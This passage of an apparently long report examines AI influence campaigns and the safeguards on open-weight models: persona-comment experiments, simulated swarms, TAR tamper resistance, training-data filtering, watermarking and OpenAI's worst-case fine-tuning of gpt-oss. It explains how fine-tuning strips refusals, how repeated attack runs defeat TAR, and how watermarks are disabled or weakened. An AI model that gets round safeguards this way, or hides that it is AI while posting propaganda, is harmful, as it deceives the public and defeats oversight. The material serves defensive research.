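Agents based on three smaller models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, often struggled to write posts that fitted the campaign and the conversation. The team ran the larger Llama model on data-centre hardware, so an operator with one gaming graphics card might have found the experiment hard to repeat in 2025, though small models have improved since.

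### Small models with political personas

Smaller models do well at the narrower job of writing one political comment in character. Olejnik (2025) tested four models that run on ordinary hardware in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. Three were open-weight models of 24 to 30 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

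Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, wrote eight personas, including an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter and an empathetic, motivational moderate, and instructed the models not to reveal that they were AI. Each persona answered 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters can mark the reply that changed their mind. For each post, every model wrote two replies as each persona, one to the original post and one to the marked reply, which gave 11,520 comments in all.

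The models never refused. With that many attempts, the true refusal rate under the same conditions is very probably below 0.03%. These were standard versions of the models, so nobody needed to download an altered one to get this result. The lack of refusals is not very surprising, since each request asked for only one comment.

The comments also stayed in character, with average scores of about four out of five for style, tone and political stance. The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model. All four models wrote more extreme replies when they had an argument to answer. Among the far-left and far-right personas, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post counted as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 85% of replies to the winning comment. Arguing with such an account may therefore provoke its most extreme posts, perhaps because the counter-argument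 gives the model something specific to attack.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, which had also written a quarter of the comments, gave all these scores. No person checked the scores, and they measure whether a comment suited its persona, not whether anyone would find it convincing. The models were much worse at keeping to the requested length of about 300 characters. When answering the original post, the best model came within 20% of that length only a quarter of the time.

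Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are feasible on consumer hardware, and that most of the remaining work is joining the parts. That goes beyond the experiment, which covered writing and grading but not accounts or readers. He also recommends that governments concentrate on detecting campaigns, because restricting access to particular models may not be enough. The experiment supports this advice better, because models from three companies behaved so similarly that withholding any one of them would have made little difference.

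### IO Factory and its simulated beliefs

A year later, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns, from studying the audience to adjusting the message after seeing the results. The simulations used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on data-centre hardware. Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 operators and an AI manager that privately sent the operators guidance. One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, while another tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

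Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for the belief in question. When a civilian encountered a post, a model judged whether it was relevant, which way it pointed and how persuasive it was. A fixed formula then calculated the change in the score by multiplying the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source, the model's confidence in its judgment, a weight for that civilian, a discount for posts the civilian had already seen, and a rate that the researchers had chosen for the topic. The post's direction determined whether the score rose or fell.

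The team ran every simulation twice, once with the operators and manager and once without them. The difference, which they call lift, is the extra movement towards the campaign's goal. If trust in institutions fell by 0.5 points with the campaign and 0.2 without it, the lift would be 0.3.

Over 13 pairs of runs, the average lift was 0.132 points for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. These lifts are about 1% to 3% of the scale, even though one in eleven accounts was an operator and roughly half the civilians had some contact with operators. The team also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, mainly to show that the software could handle it.

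All three results are statistically significant, which means only that the simulation produced them consistently. The formula guarantees some persuasion, because a post that a model judges relevant and supportive of the promoted message will normally move the reader's score if the reader trusts its source at all. The chosen rate largely determines how much persuasion occurs, and doubling it would roughly double the lift. Olejnik and colleagues say their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system to let researchers trace how a post reaches an audience and, later, rehearse defences.

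The team also measured what the civilians talked about. By the end of the campaign on public institutions, 43% of the civilian posts examined concerned that subject. In the other campaign, about 3% mentioned trust in Russia and 1% mentioned eating insects. People discuss a subject as broad as public institutions anyway, and the team didn't measure the civilians' topics in the runs without operators, so nobody can say how much of the talk the campaigns caused.

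### How close these systems come to a swarm

Researchers often call a group of such agents a swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and human replies. They need little human oversight, and they can operate across several platforms.

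A thousand fake accounts that repeat one human-written message on a schedule are therefore only an old-fashioned botnet. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues divided AI-enabled campaigns into four levels in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about the risks in Africa. The last column of the table applies their descriptions to the three tested systems.

| Level | What it involves | Closest tested system |
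|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | People use models to write, translate or vary messages | Small models with personas |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts keep distinct identities and post matching content, mostly under human direction | None |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Agents react to engagement, change messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision | The USC promoters and IO Factory |
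| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change their intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks, which keeps the campaign going | None |

The persona test belongs on the lowest level because the models wrote separate comments and had no accounts to coordinate. But they wrote in a consistent character that an account could use, which is part of the next level.

The USC promoters responded to engagement and worked together without supervision, at least in the simulation. Those that held planning meetings came closest to revising their own objectives, since they chose which tactics to pursue next. But the researchers had fixed the candidate, the hashtag and the meeting schedule. IO Factory's manager could also change its guidance, but only within a sequence of ten phases that people had designed. Both systems ran on a single imitation platform, so neither demonstrated all five parts of the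 definition.

In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply accounts, local knowledge and judgement, and models supply volume and translation. The campaigns that US officials had described a month earlier would reach the third level if agents really ran them with "minimal human interaction", as The Indian Express reported. IntelEye's purchase of accounts looks more like the work of a mixed team.

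### How persuasive models are in a chat

The best evidence that models can change political views comes from experiments in which people talked with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Training finished models further made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual.

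These percentages are relative differences in persuasiveness between two versions of a model, not the share of people who changed their minds. If a model moved people by an average of 10 points on some scale, a version that was 51% more persuasive would move them by about 15.

The extra training also worked on small open models. According to Olejnik's summary of the study, after this training a Llama model with eight billion parameters matched or exceeded GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model from OpenAI, in several settings. This limits what a developer achieves by releasing only its smaller models, since other people can train them further. The result is consistent with the USC team's trouble with small models, because writing one side of a conversation is easier than running a campaign over many rounds.

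The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the models made and found that the methods worked by getting models to use more information, some of it false. A company that sells a general assistant has a commercial reason not to sacrifice accuracy for persuasiveness, but an anonymous operator may not care about accuracy.

Models have since done well against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. There is now little reason to doubt that a good model can argue as well as a skilled person when somebody is willing to listen.

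### Why a feed is different

People in these experiments have agreed to take part, and they exchange messages with the model, so it can respond to their particular objections. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't agreed to read a post and may never see it, or may look at it for only a second. They also have no reason to trust an unknown account.

Suppose an argument persuades one in 20 of the people who read it to the end. In an experiment where 1,000 participants all finish it, it would persuade 50. If 100 people see the same argument online and one in ten reads it all, it would persuade an average of 0.5 people.

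Older evidence from real feeds is consistent with this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, targeted American users of Twitter. In a study cited by Schroeder and colleagues in their Science paper, researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content. They detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people were too slow and expensive to adapt such a campaign, and that AI could remove those limits. It could, but faster writing wouldn't by itself widen the audience beyond that 1%.

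Replies are somewhere between a feed and a chat. An agent that answers a stranger's post may start an argument that lasts ten messages, and it can do this in thousands of threads at once. Olejnik mentions an unattributed field report from ChangeMyView, which indicated that AI-written comments could be more persuasive than those written by people, especially when they were personalised. That experiment reached real users who did not have to be there, but people go to ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged, so they are closer to willing participants than most people on X.

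### Persuasion by apparent agreement

The swarm researchers worry mainly about "synthetic consensus", which Schroeder and colleagues describe in the Science paper as many agents with different voices appearing to have reached the same opinion independently. People often judge what is reasonable by what others around them seem to think. If 40 neighbours complain about a new tax, that is normally evidence that the tax is unpopular, but it is very weak evidence if one operator controls all 40.

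Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), by a member of the same group, describes a 2023 campaign that used a simple form of this. More than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams replied to and re-shared each other's posts on X, and its recommendation system then showed the posts to more people. Researchers found the bots because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals word for word, including its apology for being unable to comply. A model that never refuses, as in Olejnik's test, would not have produced the refusals that exposed them.

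That case is better evidence that bots can gain visibility than that they can change opinions. The USC results have a similar limit, because the audience was the same Llama model in 40 other roles. Promoters readily produced a chorus of agreement, but the model may respond to a crowd quite differently from a person. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional and accept that platform design and public scepticism could reduce them.

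Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. This position is more cautious than the swarm researchers' but compatible with it, since they describe what could happen and DiResta asks what has been shown. On present evidence, DiResta's position is the safer guide to effects, because the experiments show that agents can produce a campaign and that a model can persuade someone in a conversation, but not that a feed full of agents changes what strangers believe.

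Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Researchers at Clemson University followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign through social media and into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses the idea that such operations now try mainly to change what people talk about. A false story can take up a politician's week even if most readers reject it. By that standard, an agent promoting a meme succeeds when people repeat it, whatever they believe.

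A direct test would have to place agents among people who don't know they are in an experiment, and critics condemned Kilcher for doing that. Researchers could avoid this by studying campaigns that are already running, but according to the Salon article, they no longer have access to the platform data they would need.

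## Attempts to build lasting safeguards into the weights

None of the four small models that Olejnik tested refused to write political comments in character. Training them to refuse would have done little to stop anyone who had the weights, because cheap fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive changes to a model. Some train the model against simulated attacks, some keep dangerous material out of its training data, and others give it a mark that identifies its text or the models derived from it. Most work on removing abilities is about weapons, and it is much better suited to that problem than to an agent that writes posts.

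### Training a model against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks its own model before release and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. The team mainly aimed to remove knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to keep attackers from restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning.

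In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to fit them. The team assumed that an attacker could run about 500 steps, but could not spend a large share of what the model's original training cost. Someone with that much money could train a model with no safeguards.

TAR searches for weights, written θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

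$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L<sub>TR</sub> is a penalty that rises as the attacked model gets better at the hazardous subject, and 𝔼 means TAR averages this penalty over many attacks. L<sub>retain</sub> is a penalty for getting worse at everything else, measured on the model before any attack. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts. For biology, the team used 4 for L<sub>TR</sub> and 1 for L<sub>retain</sub>.

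TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard against the hazardous subject. In each round, it simulates several attacks, each of which fine-tunes the current weights for 64 steps. It then measures how confidently the attacked versions predict the next word of hazardous text, and penalizes confident predictions heavily. Next, it estimates which small change to the pre-attack weights would have made those predictions less confident. Calculating this exactly would require tracing the change through every step of every attack, so TAR approximates it by treating each attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

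Next, the program gives the unattacked model some ordinary text and works out which change would keep its predictions accurate and its internal activity close to what it was at the start. It adds this change to the earlier one, applies the sum to the original weights, discards the attacked versions and begins again. The runs for weapons knowledge took 750 rounds.

The team found that they had to reward the model for uncertainty instead of error. An uncertain model spreads its guesses over many possible words. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell, so an attacker who kept going got through. Rewarding uncertainty eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

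The team then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on the finished models, including kinds they had not used in TAR training. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Hazardous subject, TAR before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
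| Hazardous subject, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR before attacks | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Models with older defences scored between 61% and 66% on the biology questions after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. It lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points on average.

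TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which matter more for influence operations because a model that refuses to run fake accounts still has the writing ability needed to run them. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

### How the defence held up

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) soon found that the biology result was fragile. Fine-tuning involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples, so they repeated three of the original team's attacks five times each. Some runs failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But the best run of each attack brought the score on the hazardous questions back above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The best run matters because an attacker needs only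 one success and can keep the resulting weights.

The defended model had also lost more than the original tests showed. Its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74% to 5%, often because it wrote nonsense. It gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions from a set that included "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with requests for other kinds of harm, and its compliance rate on one test of harmful requests rose from 4% to 19%.

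When this re-test was done, TAR's makers claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the current version of their paper, which cites the re-test, they claim hundreds. Qi and colleagues would like developers to make specific, limited claims about their safeguards, as safe manufacturers do. One common rating, for example, certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

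A wider comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had added defences. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that agrees to everything but gives useless answers doesn't help an attacker.

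Every model scored above 0.74 after its most damaging attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but a model defended with it scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. A few trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that larger models are no safer.

Some defences did work against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences in this trial brought the score below 0.82. Resistance to weak attacks still has some value, because harmless fine-tuning, such as a hobbyist giving a model a new sense of humour, can weaken refusals by accident.

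These results fit a wider pattern. In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026, preprint 2025), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", which means training a model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. If so, the practical aim is to make removing safeguards tedious enough to deter people.

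### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Training a finished model to forget something seems to hide the knowledge more than remove it, which would explain why a small amount of fine-tuning brings it back. A developer can instead keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

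The researchers used another model to list terms from scientific papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, though many of these were harmless. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored some of them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

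The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, they did no better than guessing. They also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much hostile training as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke one of those defences but made no difference to the filtered models.

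Each attack still took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text. Their own text came from a research collection of 24,453 documents. The collection and its accompanying tests cost their makers more than $200,000 to produce.

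Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. A defence added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less for weapons than it seems, because a person who can already find the right paper gets limited extra help from the model. Casper and colleagues add that experts search better than novices and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test with large models.

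These were small models by current standards. The team had not trained them to chat or act as agents, and it tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results, and one on OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that cuts individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removes the unwanted ability with less damage to the model's other abilities, and it worked better on larger models. The same paper warns that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from some that a user puts in the prompt.

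### How a watermark works

A statistical watermark biases a model's choice of words in a pattern that readers won't notice but a program can test for. It doesn't stop the model from writing anything. In a simple version, a secret key and the previous word determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red halves, so the split changes with each new word. The model slightly favours green words, which anyone with the key can count.

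In a 200-word text, a person who has never seen the key will use a green word about half the time. The expected count is therefore 100, and the actual count will seldom be more than 14 above or below that. A watermarked model that picks green words 70% of the time will produce about 140. If each word is an independent choice, unmarked text would reach 140 less than once in ten million tries.

With the same bias, a 20-word caption would contain about 14 green words, compared with the ten expected by chance. Ordinary text contains at least that many about 6% of the time, so one caption is not enough to show that text is watermarked. Somebody with the key could pool many captions from one account, or from several accounts that seem to work together, as long as the captions are not copies of one another.

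Pooling is necessary because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a large network. Researchers usually report how much marked text a test catches when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of unmarked text. If people on a network write a million posts a day, wrongly flagging 1% of them would mean 10,000 false accusations daily.

### Why an operator need not keep the mark

The provider of a hosted model can add the watermark's bias on its own servers, where customers can't change it. With a downloaded model, the software that picks each word runs on the operator's machine. Casper and colleagues point out that users can simply disable this kind of watermark.

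Developers can instead train the bias into the weights with little loss of quality. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), watermarked versions of a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored within about two percentage points of the original on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. Making the bias last is harder. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests a watermark called OpenMark in another Llama model of that size. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 70% of the marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems. After 1,500 steps it caught 37%, compared with 23% for the best rival method. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 17% of OpenMark's text after 1,500 steps.

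Merging the marked model with the unmarked original by averaging their weights also left OpenMark detectable only 57% of the time at the 5% rate. Compression seems to do less damage, though the evidence conflicts. The watermarks tested in *OpenMarkX* remained reliable after quantisation, a form of compression, but Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the common changes that can make a watermark undetectable.

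By August 2026 the methods had improved, but the problem remained. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every watermark tested in a Llama 2 model grew weaker during further training on web text, although the paper's new method, also called OpenStamp, held up best. The paper also notes that after a model has learned to follow instructions, its mark can remain strong in general text but fade in its answers to requests, which are what an agent would post.

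An operator might thus weaken a watermark unintentionally by giving a model a personality, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. An operator who wants to avoid watermarks can pick one of the many models that never had one, and developers can't add one to copies that people already hold. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI acknowledge this problem in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They write that no one can enforce the labelling of AI text once the weights are public, and that this makes large persuasion campaigns cheaper. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

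Even a watermark that nobody could remove would show only that a particular model wrote the text. Many people use AI to write posts they mean sincerely, and Truth Terminal's followers knew that it was an AI. A platform would still need evidence that someone was hiding who controlled the accounts. A watermark could help most by linking accounts that already look suspicious for other reasons.

### Tracing a model's descendants

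Other methods identify the model instead of its text. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy usually resembles its parent. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models come from separate training runs, and a method that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone. A model hub could use these to find unlabelled copies of a model it had removed, and a developer could use them to enforce a licence.

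Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. The methods also work less well on models with several parents. Most of the tests need the weights, which is a bigger limitation when investigating influence operations. Outsiders can get the weights only if the operator publishes them or an investigator seizes the machine, and a social network has only the posts. A newer method works from a model's outputs, but the review describes it only as having the potential to help.

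Few developers report using any of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, watermarks or other ways of tracing a model, and only OpenAI's described tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Some developers may have used methods they didn't write about. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have little commercial reason to invest in these safeguards.

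### Why promotional writing is harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training and data filtering both depend on separating what the model should lose from what it should keep. For weapons-related biology, a list of technical terms roughly separated out 8% of the documents, but promotion has no such distinctive vocabulary. A model can learn to write a persuasive post from advertisements, film reviews, opinion columns, charity appeals and arguments between strangers. A filter that caught all of these would remove a large part of ordinary human writing, and the model could still learn how people talk from the rest.

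The same difficulty puts the two penalties in TAR's formula in conflict. Suppose the hazardous text is a funny frog caption written for a hidden sponsor, and the ordinary text is a funny frog caption with no sponsor. A change that makes the model worse at writing the first also makes it worse at writing the second. TAR's side effects suggest how far the damage could spread. An attempt to remove knowledge of one part of biology left a model unable to answer simple questions about the rest of biology, and most of what people use language models to write is closely related to promotional writing.

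Attackers would also find it easier to restore the skill. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the cost of good training text would slow down anyone trying to restore knowledge about weapons, but text that teaches a model to post is free, like the public collection that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. The operator may not need to train anything, because agent software normally puts other people's posts into the prompt on every turn, which supplies the missing material in the same way as an attack in the biology experiment.

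Some experiments support this argument. Two other research teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those teams and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not on what they call propensities, such as going along with a harmful request or being rude, which requires no rare facts. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way.

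O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the experiments behind it tested toxicity and compliance, not promotion. Toxicity is a reasonable stand-in for promotion because writing an insult or a caption takes only common words and a sense of how people react. The argument is weaker for unusually skilled persuasion, which could depend on something narrower, but operators who post in bulk don't need that level of skill.

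Developers could instead try to remove only the model's willingness to deceive and leave its writing ability intact. That willingness is also a propensity, and the closest test of removing it is TAR's work on refusals, which had poor results. The model would also have to recognise deception in a single request that looks like ordinary marketing, which it usually can't do even when it runs on its developer's servers.

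### What a developer could still leave out

Some of what a campaign needs is narrower than writing skill, such as detailed technical knowledge of how platforms catch fake accounts. This knowledge probably comes from relatively few documents, so a filter might remove much of it. But the benefit would be small, because the knowledge goes out of date and an agent with a browser could look up newer material. People who defend platforms also need it. IntelEye had capable agents and still bought its accounts, so it may not have needed better advice from a model.

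Developers could also leave most text in a particular language out of the training data. The model would then write poor propaganda in that language, and an operator would need a lot of text to teach it. But this would also deprive everyone who speaks the language of a useful model. Tse and colleagues count better service for speakers of less common languages among the main benefits of publishing weights. The approach would not work for widely spoken languages, because the operator could choose another developer's model.

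A developer could also give a model less training in using tools and pursuing a goal over many turns. This might have more effect on campaigns, because the smaller models in the University of Southern California experiment often failed to write posts that fitted the conversation. But businesses want those abilities for bookkeeping and programming, and Meta advertised Muse Glimmer partly on how quickly it could become an agent. Agent software can also compensate for some of a model's weaknesses by keeping notes and breaking a job into short tasks.

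Developers can most easily leave out the extra training that makes a model more persuasive. Most users would lose little without it, since the models that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive were also less accurate. But the training also works on small open models, so an operator with the weights could add it later.

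## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: the decision to publish weights

Fine-tuning can undo most safeguards inside a model, so a developer's most important decision is whether to publish the weights. OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2025 with two language models called gpt-oss. Its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one in biology and hacking, and the company released both models on 5 August. It did not run a similar test for propaganda, which it had dropped from its main risk framework four months earlier.

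OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to cause harm, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Before the release, it could still retrain the models, delay them or keep them on its own servers.

The two gpt-oss models have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger fits on one data-centre GPU, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI trained both to browse the web, run code and call other tools, so either could be used as an agent.

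### Training a worst-case version

Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated the possible harm by reporting how reliably the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change. They instead acted as an attacker would, making the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before testing it.

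The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. In one stage, the program rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

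For biology, the team also trained the model to look things up with a web browser and to answer specialists' questions. Initial tests had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used a second model to insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained the first to find them. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

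The team mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals and also tested three Chinese open-weight models. The table's results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss come from Wallace and colleagues, except the score on hacking puzzles, which comes from OpenAI.

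| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Four biology tests by an outside group, average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
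| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking, because most of its failures were unrelated to security. The model used its time badly, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

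### How firm the comparison was

The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. The team did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so an attacker who did might have got higher scores from them. But an attacker with more training data or better agent software than the team had might also have got more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and warn that random noise made some of the scores hard to tell apart.

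OpenAI also showed a draft to three outside reviewers: the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

The conclusion depended partly on timing, since the same weights would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned version generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while the work was under way. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them advanced enough that gpt-oss did not stand out.

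### What happened to persuasion

In a 2023 description of its future Preparedness Framework, written for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI gave persuasion as one of four examples of risks it planned to track. Under the rules that OpenAI (2025) described in February of that year, it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. Its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A model that scored one level higher would have needed safeguards to bring it down to medium, and an operator could remove those safeguards from a downloaded copy.

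In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing models for persuasion risks before release (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't say which criteria they fail, but it refers to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, so severity was probably the main reason.

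That reason is defensible, because nobody has shown that any of the influence campaigns of 2025 and 2026 changed a vote, let alone caused damage on that scale. It would have been harder to use the "net new" criterion against persuasion, which concerns whether someone could have achieved the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021. A small company could hardly have paid people in 2021 to write individual replies from a thousand accounts, as IntelEye's agents later did.

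Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping the category entirely. He had considered it one of the best parts of the first version, and one that other laboratories' frameworks lacked. Microsoft's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a similar category, harmful manipulation, in its list of capability thresholds.

Neither Wallace and colleagues nor the model card reports a test of how well gpt-oss could persuade people or run a campaign. Disinformation appears only in a test of trick prompts meant to get round refusals, where OpenAI grouped it with abuse and hate. The larger model gave safe answers 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 98.2%. But OpenAI ran this test on the unmodified models, and Wallace and colleagues had called that kind of evidence inadequate.

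OpenAI could have run a better test by training gpt-oss and a few older open-weight models to be more persuasive and measuring the effect on volunteers, as Hackenburg's team did with models that same year. The difference between gpt-oss and the older models would probably have been small, given how readily Olejnik's small models wrote political comments. But the result would have given later developers a figure to compare their own models with.

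### Whether OpenAI's other measures reach a downloaded model

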